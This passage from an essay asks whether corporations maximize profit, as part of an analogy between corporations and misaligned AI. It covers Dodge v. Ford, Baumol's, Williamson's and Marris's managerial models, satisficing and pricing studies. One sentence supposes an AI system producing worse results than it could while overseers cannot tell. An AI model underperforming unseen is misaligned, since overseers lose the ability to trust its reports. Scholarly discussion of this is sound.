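John and Horace Dodge each owned 5% of the Ford Motor Company, and Henry Ford owned 59%. According to *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Bainbridge, 2023), the brothers had used their dividends to help start their own carmaker. Ford then stopped paying special dividends, although the company had just earned almost $60 million in a year. He cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and planned a huge new plant on the River Rouge. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the judges estimated that the company could have taken in at least $48 million more by keeping the old price. In his written answer, Ford defended the price cuts as good for shareholders in the long run, but his testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and should share it with the public.

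The court in *Dodge v. Ford* held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors could decide how to pursue that goal, and could build a hospital for their workers while pursuing it, but they could not adopt a different one. The court upheld an order to pay a dividend of about $19 million. It refused to stop Ford's expansion, because the larger plant might eventually be profitable and "the judges are not business experts". The law professor Mark Roe (2021), in his paper *Dodge v. Ford*, points out that the Dodge brothers had sued to stop the expansion, so they lost on that point.

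Lynn Stout, who taught law at UCLA, thought that law schools should stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*. In *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey 2008), she argued that no modern jurisdiction requires directors to maximize shareholders' wealth. She regarded the court's famous sentence about a corporation's purpose as unnecessary to the decision, and Rhee (2023) also calls it gratuitous. She thought the case was too old to rely on and that Delaware's courts had not followed it.

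Bainbridge, Stout's former colleague, defends shareholder primacy. He found that lawyers at the time took the sentence as settled law, and that Michigan's Supreme Court reaffirmed it in April 2022. For Delaware law, he relies on *Katz v. Oak Industries* (1986), in which a bondholder complained that a struggling company's rescue plan favoured shareholders at bondholders' expense. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must "attempt, within the law, to maximize" the shareholders' long-run interests, and that others may sometimes lose as a result. Stout argued that "attempt" and "long-run" allow directors to favour other people. Bainbridge answered that the law requires directors to try because it can hardly require them to succeed.

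A later Delaware case, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), also supports him. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, and did not want to make more money from it. eBay had bought 28.4% of the shares. The two men adopted a rights plan, a device that penalizes anyone who acquires a large block of shares. They told the court that they wanted to stop eBay from buying their heirs' shares and running the site for profit. The judge found instead that they had acted to punish eBay for competing with craigslist, and he cancelled the plan. He admired their wish to serve communities, but he wrote that a for-profit corporation was the wrong vehicle for pure philanthropy when other shareholders wanted a return.

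Even so, he did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements, and he noted that the two men could keep the site as it was as long as they held a majority. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, he also let them keep a change to the board's structure that prevented eBay from electing a director on its own.

Directors face little legal risk if they justify their decisions as good for shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave a decision alone if the directors made it in good faith, with reasonable care and without a personal stake, even if it turns out badly. The judge in the eBay case explained that the rule covers rational decisions to give to charity or pay higher wages in the belief that shareholders will eventually benefit. An article in *AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1*, a business-law journal, suggests that Ford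 and the men who ran craigslist might have won if they had tried harder to connect their decisions with shareholders' long-term wealth. In an abstract posted on Legal History Blog (2007), M. Todd Henderson calls wealth maximization a standard of conduct for directors rather than a legal mandate.

The US Supreme Court touched on the question in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The owners of a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives in their employees' health insurance. The government replied that a for-profit corporation cannot exercise religion, because its only purpose is to make money. Justice Samuel Alito rejected this in his opinion, writing that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else" (quoted in Acton Institute's *Justice Alito*). Johnson agrees in *Corporate Law After Hobby Lobby*,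 describing state law as "essentially agnostic" about what a corporation is for.

The Hobby Lobby ruling supports Stout less than it may appear to. State courts have final authority over state company law, and Hobby Lobby belonged to a single family whose members agreed. The judge in the eBay case had said that there would have been no one to object if Newmark and Buckmaster's decisions had affected no other shareholders. The two decisions are consistent if shareholders who agree can run a company for any lawful purpose, but a shareholder who wants returns can sometimes sue.

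Since 2013 Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit, such as cleaner rivers. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Defenders of shareholder primacy can argue that this new form would have been unnecessary if ordinary directors were already free to do the same. Stout's side can answer that founders wanted to be sure of that freedom. The statute doesn't specify how much profit to give up for cleaner rivers, so these directors have no single scale on which to rank their options.

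Bainbridge is probably right about what Delaware and Michigan courts tell directors to aim for, at least when shareholders disagree. But Stout is closer to the truth about what courts make directors do. A judge can ask whether the directors were honest and careful, but doesn't look for a more profitable plan they missed. The law therefore gives some support to step 2 and very little to step 3, the claim that a corporation is a maximizer.

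### How much agency the comparison needs

People who use the comparison to condemn corporations need to assume hardly any corporate agency. In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. As List recounts, an inquiry found terrible safety procedures at the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. He thinks the law could have closed this gap by holding the company itself responsible. That seems reasonable, but being responsible for the deaths doesn't make the company a misaligned agent in the sense that AI researchers use. For that, the deaths would have to result from the company's pursuit of some goal, perhaps saving money, rather than from sloppiness.

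Using methods of controlling corporations to control AI requires a closer analogy between the two. A regulator who raises a fine for pollution expects the company to learn of the increase, work out what it will cost and change its plans. Many companies can do this well enough to count as agents on List's conditions, even if their directors don't get along.

The argument that people have nothing to fear from AI, because they have already survived corporations, depends on step 3. To maximize profit, a company would need to rank its most profitable option first, and its ranking would have to stay the same when the chair changes the order of the votes or a new chief executive arrives. Ford could give his company a steady ranking, but he didn't want to base it on profit alone. A board whose members all want profit can still end up with inconsistent views, as Ana, Ben and Carla did over the factory.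 In a large company, the directors also depend on salaried managers to draw up the plans they vote on, and those managers have their own aims.

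## What managers pursue: the models of Baumol, Williamson and Marris

By 1930 about half a million people owned shares in AT&T, the American telephone company, but none of them held enough to run it, so its managers did. Berle and Means, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), argued that many of the largest American companies had become like this, with "no dominant owners". Economists call it the separation of ownership and control when salaried managers, not shareholders, run a company. Such a company might pursue something other than profit even if all its shareholders want profit.

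In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Gardiner Means (1931), who worked with the lawyer Adolf Berle, sorted the 200 largest American corporations by who controlled them. Some had an owner with all or most of the shares. Others were controlled through a legal device, such as non-voting shares, or through a minority stake large enough to win the votes at most shareholder meetings. Managers controlled the rest. According to Rogalska (2014), in *Przedsiębiorstwo w ujęciu menedżerskich teorii firmy*, a Polish survey of this literature, Berle and Means counted a company as management-controlled if no shareholder or group held more than 20%. By that test, managers controlled 44% of the 200 companies.

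A small shareholder has little reason to resist. If she owns $5,000 of shares and better management would raise their value by a tenth, she would gain only $500. That won't pay for a campaign against the board, and selling her shares is easier. Later writers have challenged Berle and Means's account, but the law professors Cheffins and Bank still consider it an appropriate starting point for studying American companies.

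Berle and Means asked whether there was any reason to assume that the people in control would serve the shareholders. Three economists answered with formal models between 1958 and 1964. William Baumol thought managers wanted sales, Oliver Williamson thought they wanted staff, comforts and money for their own projects, and Robin Marris thought they wanted growth. In all three models, managers must make enough profit to keep shareholders from objecting. Economists call managers' freedom to pursue their own aims once they have met that requirement managerial discretion.

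### Baumol and sales

Baumol noticed that when he asked managers how business was, they talked about sales. He thought they had good reason to, because executives' salaries and standing seemed to depend more on company size than on profits, and a company with falling sales could lose customers, retailers and lenders. So he proposed that managers maximize revenue, the total that customers pay, as long as profit does not fall below a minimum.

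Suppose a company can sell Q lamps a day at a price of 100 − Q dollars each. Each lamp costs $40 to make, and the company also pays $100 a day in overheads, such as rent, however many lamps it makes. Its daily profit is

(100 − Q) × Q − 40Q − 100 = 60Q − Q² − 100.

Profit is highest at 30 lamps, which sell for $70 each, and comes to $800. Revenue is highest at 50 lamps, but profit there is only $400. If the shareholders would revolt at anything below $700, the managers need to find the outputs at which

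60Q − Q² − 100 = 700.

The two options are 20 lamps, which bring in $1,600, and 40 lamps, which bring in $2,400, so the managers make 40 and charge $60 each. A profit maximizer would not make the last of those lamps, because it adds about $20 to revenue and costs $40 to make.

Unlike profit maximization, the model predicts that a rise in overheads can change a company's price and output. Suppose the rent goes up by $84 a day. A profit maximizer keeps its price the same, because it owes the extra rent however many lamps it makes, and 30 is still the most profitable output. The company that maximizes revenue was earning exactly its minimum profit, so it has to recover the $84 by cutting output to 34 lamps and raising the price to $66.

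| | Lamps | Price | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit maximizer | 30 | $70 | $2,100 | $800 |
| Revenue maximizer | 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $700 |
| Profit maximizer, higher rent | 30 | $70 | $2,100 | $716 |
| Revenue maximizer, higher rent | 34 | $66 | $2,244 | $700 |

A fixed tax of $84 a day would have the same effects. The revenue maximizer can pass the burden on to its customers because it had been charging less than the most profitable price.

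Baumol added the minimum profit after his first draft. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traced it to letters among the papers of the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Galbraith had argued in 1957 that large companies with few competitors keep their prices steady to reduce uncertainty, and so do not charge the most profitable price. Baumol agreed with the conclusion but objected that a preference for steady prices didn't explain why a price was $60 rather than $90. In January 1958 he sent Galbraith a manuscript proposing that managers maximize sales.

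Galbraith replied that the manuscript contained "a major contradiction", because Baumol's managers cared about sales when they set prices but about profits when they decided what to invest in. Four days later Baumol admitted that sales and profits could not both be the more important goal. He wrote that the best general statement he could offer was that companies maximize sales as long as profits do not fall below some minimum. He published the theory that August.

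*The Revenue Maximization Oligopoly Model* (Haveman and De Bartolo, 1968) analyzes the case where managers choose price, output and advertising together. Baumol assumed that more advertising always brings in some more revenue, even if it doesn't pay for itself. His managers therefore never leave profit above the required minimum, because they can always raise revenue by spending the excess on advertising. They divide their spending so that the last dollar brings in the same revenue whether it goes to production or advertising. That revenue is less than a dollar, whereas a profit maximizer's last dollar brings in exactly a dollar.

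Clarke (1984) showed in *A Note on Revenue‐Maximising Oligopoly* that the price rises in this model when more revenue-maximizing companies share a market, whereas economists usually expect additional sellers to lower prices. Each newcomer has its own overheads and minimum profit, and customers have to cover them all. This would be a strange way for most markets to work, and Baumol did not claim that they did. In *On the Theory of Oligopoly* (reprinted 1972), he wrote that the model "does not pretend to generality" and rested on his own "rather spotty observation" of American firms.

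*Organizational Goals-III*, by Kaur, summarizes another objection, from the economist William Shepherd. Suppose that rival lampmakers would match any price cut but ignore any price rise. A company charging $70 would then win few customers by cutting to $60, and its revenue might fall along with its profit. The same price could therefore maximize both revenue and profit, though managers who wanted sales could still spend more on advertising than a profit maximizer would.

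### Williamson and staff

Williamson wrote his dissertation at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. It grew out of a project there on how firms actually make decisions (Augier, 2009, *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*). He kept the assumption that managers maximize, but in his model they maximize their own satisfaction, and profit is only one contributor to it. In *Managerial Discretion Models* (reprinted 1972), he used the term "expense preference" for managers' liking for certain kinds of spending as ends in themselves.

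Economists write the managers' satisfaction as a function U(S, M, D). S is spending on staff, including the managers' own salaries. M is spending on perquisites that the work doesn't require, such as a grander office or a chauffeur. D is discretionary profit, the money managers have left for projects of their choice after paying taxes and giving the shareholders their minimum. Surplus staff and perquisites are both kinds of organizational slack, meaning resources a firm holds or spends beyond what its work requires.

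Staff matter because a manager with 50 subordinates usually has higher pay, more prestige and a safer job than one with five. A profit maximizer would hire an analyst for $80,000 a year only if she brought in at least that much. One of Williamson's managers might hire her even if she brought in only $60,000, if having her in the department was worth more to him than the $20,000 in lost profit. He would stop hiring when he would rather have the money for other things than add another analyst.

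This explains why staff numbers might rise steeply in good years and fall steeply in bad ones. Imagine that a company could earn $800,000 in an ordinary year if it employed nobody it didn't need, and that its shareholders insist on $700,000. That leaves $100,000 for the managers to spend as they like. Suppose they always spend half of this surplus on unneeded staff and half on pet projects, so $50,000 goes to each. In a boom the company could earn $1 million, which leaves the managers $300,000. The budget for unneeded staff triples to $150,000, although potential profit has risen by only a quarter. In a slump potential profit falls to $720,000, 10% below the ordinary year, but the budget for unneeded staff falls by 80%, to $10,000, and the company dismisses people whom a profit maximizer would never have employed.

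Williamson had seen something like this at companies he studied. One company whose profits had fallen sharply cut the salaried staff at its plants by about a third and its headquarters staff by about two-fifths, while production carried on much as before. He also saw that at some companies with unsteady demand, office employment varied more over the business cycle than factory employment did. That is surprising if office staff do fixed tasks, such as keeping the accounts, that a company needs done however much it sells.

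These cases suggest that the dismissed staff were useless, but steady production doesn't prove it. A company that stops training its engineers may not suffer for years. The economist Sidney Winter argued that administrative staff may create assets that outsiders can't see and current production doesn't need, but on which the company's future depends. Such staff would look the same as surplus staff in the accounts.

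A 50% tax on profits shouldn't change a profit maximizer's plans, because the plan that yields the most before tax also yields the most after it. For Williamson's managers, though, the tax makes staff cheaper, since a dollar spent on an assistant now reduces after-tax profit by only 50 cents. The tax also leaves them less to spend, so they might hire more people or fewer. Machlup (1967) pointed out in *Theories of the Firm* that a change in conditions often has both effects at once, which makes predictions difficult. He listed dozens of things that might please a manager, among them theatre tickets, conferences at resorts and a reputation for public spirit. A model that included all of them could explain any conduct after the fact. Williamson's model avoids this by including only a few, which he had to choose.

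Williamson later had a different kind of doubt about his theory. In *Microanalytic Business History*, he recalled reading the historian Alfred Chandler's account of how large American companies had reorganized. General Motors and DuPont had split themselves into divisions by product or region, each responsible for its own profits, and had set up a head office to compare the divisions and move money to the most profitable. Williamson came to think that this arrangement checked managers as an investor might, so he began to give less weight to his own theory, at least for companies organized this way. The arrangement doesn't settle who disciplines the head office, however.

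### Marris and growth

In Marris's model, managers want their company to grow as fast as it safely can. *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise* (Marris, 1963) keeps Baumol's idea of a minimum but replaces revenue with growth. Baumol was also moving toward growth, and in *On the Theory of Expansion of the Firm* (Baumol, reprinted 1972) he described his impression that it was top managers' main preoccupation. *Marris's Model of the Managerial Enterprise* (Koutsoyiannis, 1975) explains that demand for the company's products and its supply of capital must grow together. Otherwise the company ends up with idle factories or with orders it can't fill.

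To grow, a company has to reinvest profits that it could have paid out as dividends. Growing very fast also makes it less profitable, because it must win customers for unfamiliar products and new managers need time to learn to work with the old ones. Economists call the problem with new managers the Penrose effect, after Edith Penrose, who described it in 1959.

The danger of a takeover restrains the managers. If they let the share price fall far enough, somebody can buy the company cheaply, dismiss them and run it better. Marris measured this danger by the valuation ratio, which is the market value of the company's shares divided by the book value of its assets.

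A simple formula shows how the ratio depends on growth. Let p be yearly profit as a share of assets, g the growth rate, and r the return that investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. For every $100 of assets the company earns 100p and reinvests 100g, so it pays a dividend of 100(p − g). Investors value a dividend that grows at a rate g for ever by dividing it by r − g. The valuation ratio is therefore

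v = (p − g)/(r − g).

Now suppose that r is 10% and that faster growth reduces profitability according to the formula p = 0.15 − 10g².

| Growth per year | Profit per $100 of assets | Dividend per $100 of assets | Valuation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $15.00 | $15.00 | 1.50 |
| 3% | $14.10 | $11.10 | 1.59 |
| 5% | $12.50 | $7.50 | 1.50 |
| 6% | $11.40 | $5.40 | 1.35 |
| 7% | $10.10 | $3.10 | 1.03 |

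Shareholders benefit from some growth and would choose a rate close to 3%. If a takeover becomes likely once the ratio of share value to assets falls below 1.35, managers who want as much growth as possible will choose 6%. On $100 million of assets, the shares are then worth $135 million instead of about $159 million.

The takeover limit can be well below the peak because takeovers are expensive. A buyer who could restore the ratio from 1.35 to 1.59 would gain $24 million on these assets, but would have to pay its lawyers and bankers out of that, plus a premium to persuade the shareholders to sell. Rogalska puts the danger point at a ratio of 1, where investors value the company at no more than its assets. At that limit the managers could choose a growth rate slightly above 7%. In her version of the model they also like a high share price for its own sake, so they may settle on a growth rate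 between the shareholders' choice and the limit.

In Marris's model, a company grows faster, pays lower dividends and spends more on advertising and research than a profit maximizer would. When overheads rise, it slows its growth, cuts output and raises prices, whereas a profit maximizer would not react in the short run. It also grows faster if takeovers become harder. American states later passed laws that made takeovers harder, which allowed economists to test this prediction.

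Rapid growth has other possible explanations. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management entrenchment*, suggest that a chief executive may expand the company in directions that suit his own talents because this makes him harder to replace, whether or not he enjoys growth itself. If he knows railways and buys more of them, a successor who knows shipping will look like a bad choice. Baker (1979), in *Growth and Valuation in 'Managerial' Theory*, found no general reason to think that managers notice a conflict between the growth they prefer and what they believe investors want. For example, a manager who is too optimistic about a new factory may think she is serving the shareholders by building it.

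### Profits under owners and under managers

If managers give up profit for their own aims, companies they control should earn less than companies controlled by an owner. In 1968 the economists Joseph Monsen, John Chiu and David Cooley published a comparison of 36 manager-controlled and 36 owner-controlled large American companies in 12 industries from 1952 to 1963. The owner-controlled companies earned 12.8% a year on shareholders' capital, and the manager-controlled ones earned 7.3%.

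Other studies did not find this very large gap. David Kamerschen, also in 1968, studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance and found that the type of control made no significant difference to their profit rates once he allowed for other differences. The economist Robert Larner repeated Berle and Means's classification for 1963 and counted 75% of the 500 largest nonfinancial companies as management-controlled. He concluded that large corporations had departed only slightly from the pursuit of profit. A reviewer of his book, in *Book Reviews*, found the study useful but did not believe the evidence supported this conclusion, and wondered whether keeping Berle and Means's categories was so important.

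The categories are hard to apply, because a family with 15% of the shares might control one company and be powerless in another. Niemonen (1982), in *The Effects of Corporate Control on Profit Rates and Dividend Payout Ratios*, used ten years of documents and financial records to try to establish who controlled the 200 largest American industrial corporations during the 1970s.

A more basic problem is that owners do not reliably maximize profit themselves. Machlup pointed out that a wealthy owner may let other considerations into her decisions, while a professional manager may identify with the business so strongly that he pursues profit more single-mindedly than she would. Henry Ford was such an owner. *Management ownership and market valuation* adds that a manager with a large stake can be harder to discipline than one with a small stake, because nobody can outvote him. It cites a 1979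 report that no company whose insiders owned more than 30% of the shares had ever been the victim of a hostile takeover.

So the absence of a gap in profits could mean that managers pursue profit or that owners don't. Competition could also hide a difference between what managers and owners pursue. Machlup argued that managers have discretion when they don't have to worry about earnings, which depends less on who owns the shares than on whether new competitors can enter the market. If the most a lampmaker can earn is the minimum its shareholders will accept, it must make the same number of lamps whether it is run by a manager who wants sales or an owner who wants profit. The studies don't support the large sacrifice of profit that Monsen and his colleagues reported, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

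### Pay, size and profit

Baumol argued that managers want sales partly because their pay depends on them. In 1962 Joseph McGuire, John Chiu and Alvar Elbing compared executives' incomes with sales and profits at 45 of the 100 largest American industrial corporations from 1953 to 1959. They found that pay was related to sales, but found no similar relation to profits. By contrast, in 1970 Wilbur Lewellen and Blaine Huntsman found that pay at 50 large companies between 1942 and 1963 was related to profits and share values, and that sales added almost nothing to the explanation.

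The results conflict partly because large companies tend to have both large sales and large profits, which makes it hard to separate their effects on pay. Lewellen and Huntsman corrected statistically for size, which probably makes their results more reliable. But a comparison between companies can't show that a manager would earn more by making his own company bigger. Big companies may pay more because they compete for the most able managers.

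In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990), Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy used records of more than 2,000 American chief executives to estimate how much an executive's wealth changed when shareholders' wealth changed. They counted salary, bonuses, share options, the executive's own shares and the risk of dismissal. For every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, the typical chief executive gained or lost about $3.25. At that rate, one who wasted $10 million of the company's money on a headquarters he liked would lose about $32,500, which some executives might accept in exchange for the building.

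The managerial models fit the middle of the twentieth century best, when executives' pay came mostly as salary. American boards have since paid executives much more in shares and options, so executives now lose more from waste. This brings managers' aims closer to the shareholders', which is what O'Reilly objects to.

### Surplus staff

The clearest prediction of Williamson's model is that managers sheltered from competition employ too many people. Franklin Edwards tested it in 1977 on American banks, which regulation had protected from new competitors in their local markets. He found that banks spent more on staff in cities where a few banks held most of the deposits. Timothy Hannan and Ferdinand Mavinga reported in 1980 that the additional spending was greatest at banks controlled by managers rather than owners. But in 1983 Michael Smirlock and William Marshall found that the relation between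 market concentration and staff spending disappeared once they accounted for bank size. Large banks employ more people, and markets with few banks tend to have large ones.

Evidence from manufacturing gives somewhat better support. Caves and Krepps (1993), in *Fat*, studied office and other nonproduction staff in American industries between 1967 and 1986. They reasoned that surplus staff should shrink when an unexpected event, such as a surge of imports or a change of ownership, leaves a company unable to afford them. By the 1980s, import surges and ownership changes had both significantly reduced nonproduction employment. They also studied the stock market's reaction to job cuts announced between 1987 and 1991, and found that shareholders had come to welcome cuts that included office staff and were part of a reorganization.

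Caves and Krepps compared job growth in different occupations with output growth in 53 manufacturing industries during the 1970s. In the median industry, executive and managerial jobs grew 20.6 percentage points faster than output, while professional and technical jobs grew 10.5 points more slowly. If companies had been hiring office workers only because their products had become more complicated, they would presumably have wanted more engineers too.

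Even so, Caves and Krepps did not claim to have ruled out profit maximization. Even an efficient company may need fewer managers when imports take a third of the market. Surplus staff can also accumulate without anybody wanting them. Caves and Krepps found that specialists in personnel management had no generally accepted way to measure how much office workers produce, so an honest manager might employ 300 people where 250 would do without knowing it. Companies probably did have surplus staff, but the findings don't show that managers enjoyed having them.

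### Sales as a means to profit

Critics of Baumol have long replied that managers pursue sales because sales lead to profit later. A company that sells more today can buy materials more cheaply, learn to produce more efficiently and build customer loyalty. Amazon kept its prices low and made very little profit for years while its revenue grew, and its early shareholders became rich. Some of Baumol's own reasons for caring about sales fit this reading, since a profit maximizer would also worry about falling sales if they frightened away retailers and lenders.

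Baumol held that managers value sales as an end in themselves. This differs from wanting sales only for the sake of profit, because someone with that aim will give up an additional dollar of sales once it costs more than all the profit it will ever bring. The distinction is exact in Marris's model, where the value of a share already includes every future dividend. A company that grows at 6% when 3% would make its shares worth more can't justify the faster growth by appealing to long-run profits.

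In practice nobody knows the future dividends, so managers can call almost any expense an investment, and an outsider usually can't prove them wrong, as the judges in Ford's case admitted. How a company responds to higher overheads should be a better test, since a company that maximizes long-run profit also has no reason to raise its price when the rent goes up. But Galbraith argued that cautious companies normally charge less than they could, and use a rise in costs as an occasion to charge more. A price that goes up with the rent is therefore evidence against profit maximization, but not specifically for Baumol's model.

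### Misaligned with the owners

If any of these models is right, step 2 of the argument is wrong, because the company's goal is not profit. The executives whom Krugman accused of enriching themselves would fit Williamson's model.

But in one respect these models strengthen the idea that corporations are misaligned, because even the shareholders, who put up the money and choose the board, don't get what they want. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your aims rather than their own. The lamp company's shareholders can see that profit is $700 but not that it could have been $800, because only the managers know how many lamps would sell at $70. People who train an AI system may face a similar difficulty if they can check its results but don't know what better results it could have produced.

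A minimum profit requirement doesn't by itself make managers maximize profit. Baumol's managers meet the shareholders' minimum of $700 but never exceed it, because they spend anything above that on increasing sales. If the shareholders raised the minimum to $750, they would get $750. At $800, the maximum possible profit, the managers would have no discretion left and would behave exactly like profit maximizers, but to set that minimum the shareholders would need to know that $800 was possible.

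A company can be misaligned with its owners without being misaligned with everyone else. When the lamp company sells 40 lamps a day at $60 instead of 30 at $70, thirty buyers save $10 each and ten more people get a lamp for less than they would have paid. The buyers gain about $350 a day, while the shareholders lose $100. But if making each lamp puts a gram of mercury into the river, the neighbours get 40 grams a day instead of 30. A company that pursues size can therefore do more damage than one that pursues profit. For example, a carmaker with Marris's managers would put more cars on the road.

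These models keep step 3, the claim that corporations are maximizers, but only because the economists assumed it. Machlup observed that the managerial theorists had never claimed to reject maximization. They had changed what the manager maximizes and kept the mathematics. None of the tests shows that managers maximize anything. A company could have too many people at headquarters because a manager calculated exactly how many assistants he could get away with, or because he hadn't checked the payroll since profits were last poor.

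## How firms decide: targets, rules of thumb and search

Baumol, Williamson and Marris changed the assumption about what managers maximize, but they still assumed that managers could find the maximum. Herbert Simon doubted this, partly because of a budget dispute he observed in Milwaukee in the mid-1930s. The city's school board and public works department ran the playgrounds together. Their heads agreed on what the playgrounds were for, and neither seemed to want the other's responsibilities, but they argued constantly about how much to spend on upkeep and how much on people to supervise the children. Simon's economics textbooks implied that they should shift money from one to the other until an extra dollar did as much good in either place. Simon concluded that they couldn't do this. Nobody knew how much good a dollar did, and one official pictured a playground as a patch of green in a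 grey city, while the other pictured a place where children could play with an adult to guide them.

A company has the same problem when it chooses between, say, a longer warranty and a bigger advertising budget. Step 3 of the argument is that corporations are maximizers, and whether that is true depends on what they do when nobody can work out which option is best.

### Satisficing as a procedure

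Simon published his answer in 1955, two years before he first used the term "bounded rationality", according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper. The term refers to reasoning limited by a person's knowledge and ability to calculate. Simon's satisficer needs very little of either. It considers options one at a time, stops at the first that meets its aspiration level, and adjusts that level as it searches.

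One of Simon's examples was the sale of a house. Suppose a seller decides that $300,000 would be good enough. She turns down offers of $280,000 and $290,000, then accepts $305,000. If two months had passed without an offer that high, she might have lowered her target to $285,000. She doesn't need to know the most that any buyer would have paid. A maximizer would need to estimate how likely each possible offer was and how much each further week of waiting would cost her.

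The order of the offers affects the result. If someone had offered $301,000 on the first day, she would have taken that and never heard about the $305,000. A satisficing company's choice therefore depends on where its managers look first, and they tend to look at what they know. In 1958 Simon and DeWitt Dearborn examined how executives had read the same description of a troubled company. Sales and accounting executives mostly thought the company had a sales problem, while manufacturing executives thought its internal organization was at fault.

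### Goals as bargains

The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March worked with Simon at Carnegie and built a theory of the whole firm around his idea. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described the firm as a coalition of people who want different things. Augier explains that in this theory, these people continually bargain over the firm's goals, and the resulting goals may be inconsistent with one another.

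Cyert and March thought that companies typically have targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Different managers care about different targets. A sales manager wants low prices and full shelves, for example, while a production manager wants long, steady runs of the same product, and a finance director wants as little money as possible tied up in stock. Nobody works out how much market share a dollar of profit is worth. Managers treat each target as a level that is good enough, and deal with whichever one the company is currently missing. The company might build up its stock in spring because customers complain about empty shelves, then run it down in autumn because the finance director complains about the cost. A board might never agree on which aim matters more, but a company can put off the question for years by attending to one at a time.

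When a company is meeting its targets, people keep doing what worked before. Cyert and March called these habits standard operating procedures. When the company misses a target, managers search for something better, usually starting close to the problem and to what the company already does. If sales fall in Ohio, they look at the Ohio sales team, and they are unlikely to ask whether the company should be in a different business unless simpler remedies have failed.

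In Williamson's theory, managers create organizational slack, such as surplus staff, because they enjoy it. In Cyert and March's theory, slack can build up unplanned, because in good years the company has no reason to refuse its workers a little more pay, its customers a slightly lower price or its shareholders a bigger dividend. In bad years the company can take some of this back. Simon pointed out that slack makes companies harder to predict, since a firm with plenty of it can absorb a shock that would force an efficient firm to act.

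### The lamp company as a satisficer

Suppose the managers of the lamp company from the managerial models satisfice. The company could earn at most $800 a day, by charging $70 a lamp. The managers charge $75, sell 25 lamps a day and earn $775. This is above their $700 target, so nobody thinks about the price.

Then the rent rises by $84 a day and profit falls to $691, which is $9 short. Somebody now has to do something, and begins with a small change. At $74 the company sells 26 lamps and earns exactly $700, so the search stops. At $70 it would have earned $716. (If the managers had tried $76 first, profit would have fallen to $680, and they would presumably have turned round.)

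The table compares this company with a profit maximizer and with Baumol's revenue maximizer, and also covers the case where the rent returns to its old level. Each entry gives the price of a lamp followed by the daily profit.

| | Original rent | Rent up by $84 | Original rent again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit maximizer | $70, $800 | $70, $716 | $70, $800 |
| Revenue maximizer | $60, $700 | $66, $700 | $60, $700 |
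| Satisficer | $75, $775 | $74, $700 | $74, $784 |

The same rent increase leads one company to do nothing, another to raise its price by $6 and the third to cut its price by $1. When the rent comes down again, both maximizers go back to where they started. The satisficer stays at $74 because it is now well above its target, and it earns $9 a day more than before the rent rose. If it keeps earning $784 a day for long enough, its managers may come to see that as normal and raise their target.

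The direction of the satisficer's response depends on its starting price. If it had been charging $60, it would have been earning exactly $700, and after the rent rise it would have had to raise its price a dollar at a time until it reached $66. It would then have looked just like Baumol's revenue-maximizing company. An observer could tell the two apart only when the rent fell, because the revenue maximizer would go back to $60 and the satisficer would stay at $66.

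After a larger shock, such as a $110 rent increase, no price will yield a $700 profit. Managers who start at $75 and cut the price a dollar at a time will see profit rise until it reaches $690 at a price of $70, then fall when they try $69. They will have to accept a lower target, but they will also have found the most profitable price. A large enough shock can thus lead a satisficer to the price a maximizer would have chosen from the start.

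### A department store's rules

Cyert and March tested their approach by trying to predict the prices in one department of a large store. They learned the rules its staff followed and wrote them as a computer program. For ordinary goods, the main rule was to divide the wholesale cost by 0.6 and move to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $9 came out at $15, so it went on sale at $14.95. Other rules covered special sales and marking down goods that hadn't sold.

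The program's predictions matched the actual price to the penny for 188 of 197 ordinary prices, or 95%. It also got 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns right. Few economic theories predict anything so exactly. The rule for ordinary prices doesn't use an estimate of how many people would buy the article at $14.95 or at $17.95.

This is good evidence about how the staff set prices, but it doesn't show that the prices were wrong. Economists measure customers' sensitivity to price by the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −2.5, so that a 1% price rise loses 2.5% of sales, the most profitable price is

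cost × 2.5/(2.5 − 1) = cost × 1.67,

which is the same as dividing the cost by 0.6. The store might have arrived at its rule after decades of trial and error, and a rule that nobody can justify may still be the best one available. To find out whether a firm falls short of maximum profit, an economist has to measure its demand as well as its habits.

Simon complained in 1978 that nobody had directly observed a firm expanding output until marginal cost equalled marginal revenue. Economists usually offered weaker evidence, such as the fact that people buy less of a thing when its price goes up. But the economist Gary Becker had shown that people would do that under almost any rule of behaviour, because they can afford less when the price is higher. Detailed records of prices and sales have since made better tests possible.

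### One price for every town

To maximize profit, a supermarket chain with branches in rich and poor areas should charge more where customers are less sensitive to price. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) checked whether chains do this. They used scanner records from 2006 to 2014 for 1,365 products in 9,415 American food stores belonging to 64 chains, and estimated each store's elasticity of demand from how its weekly sales changed with its prices.

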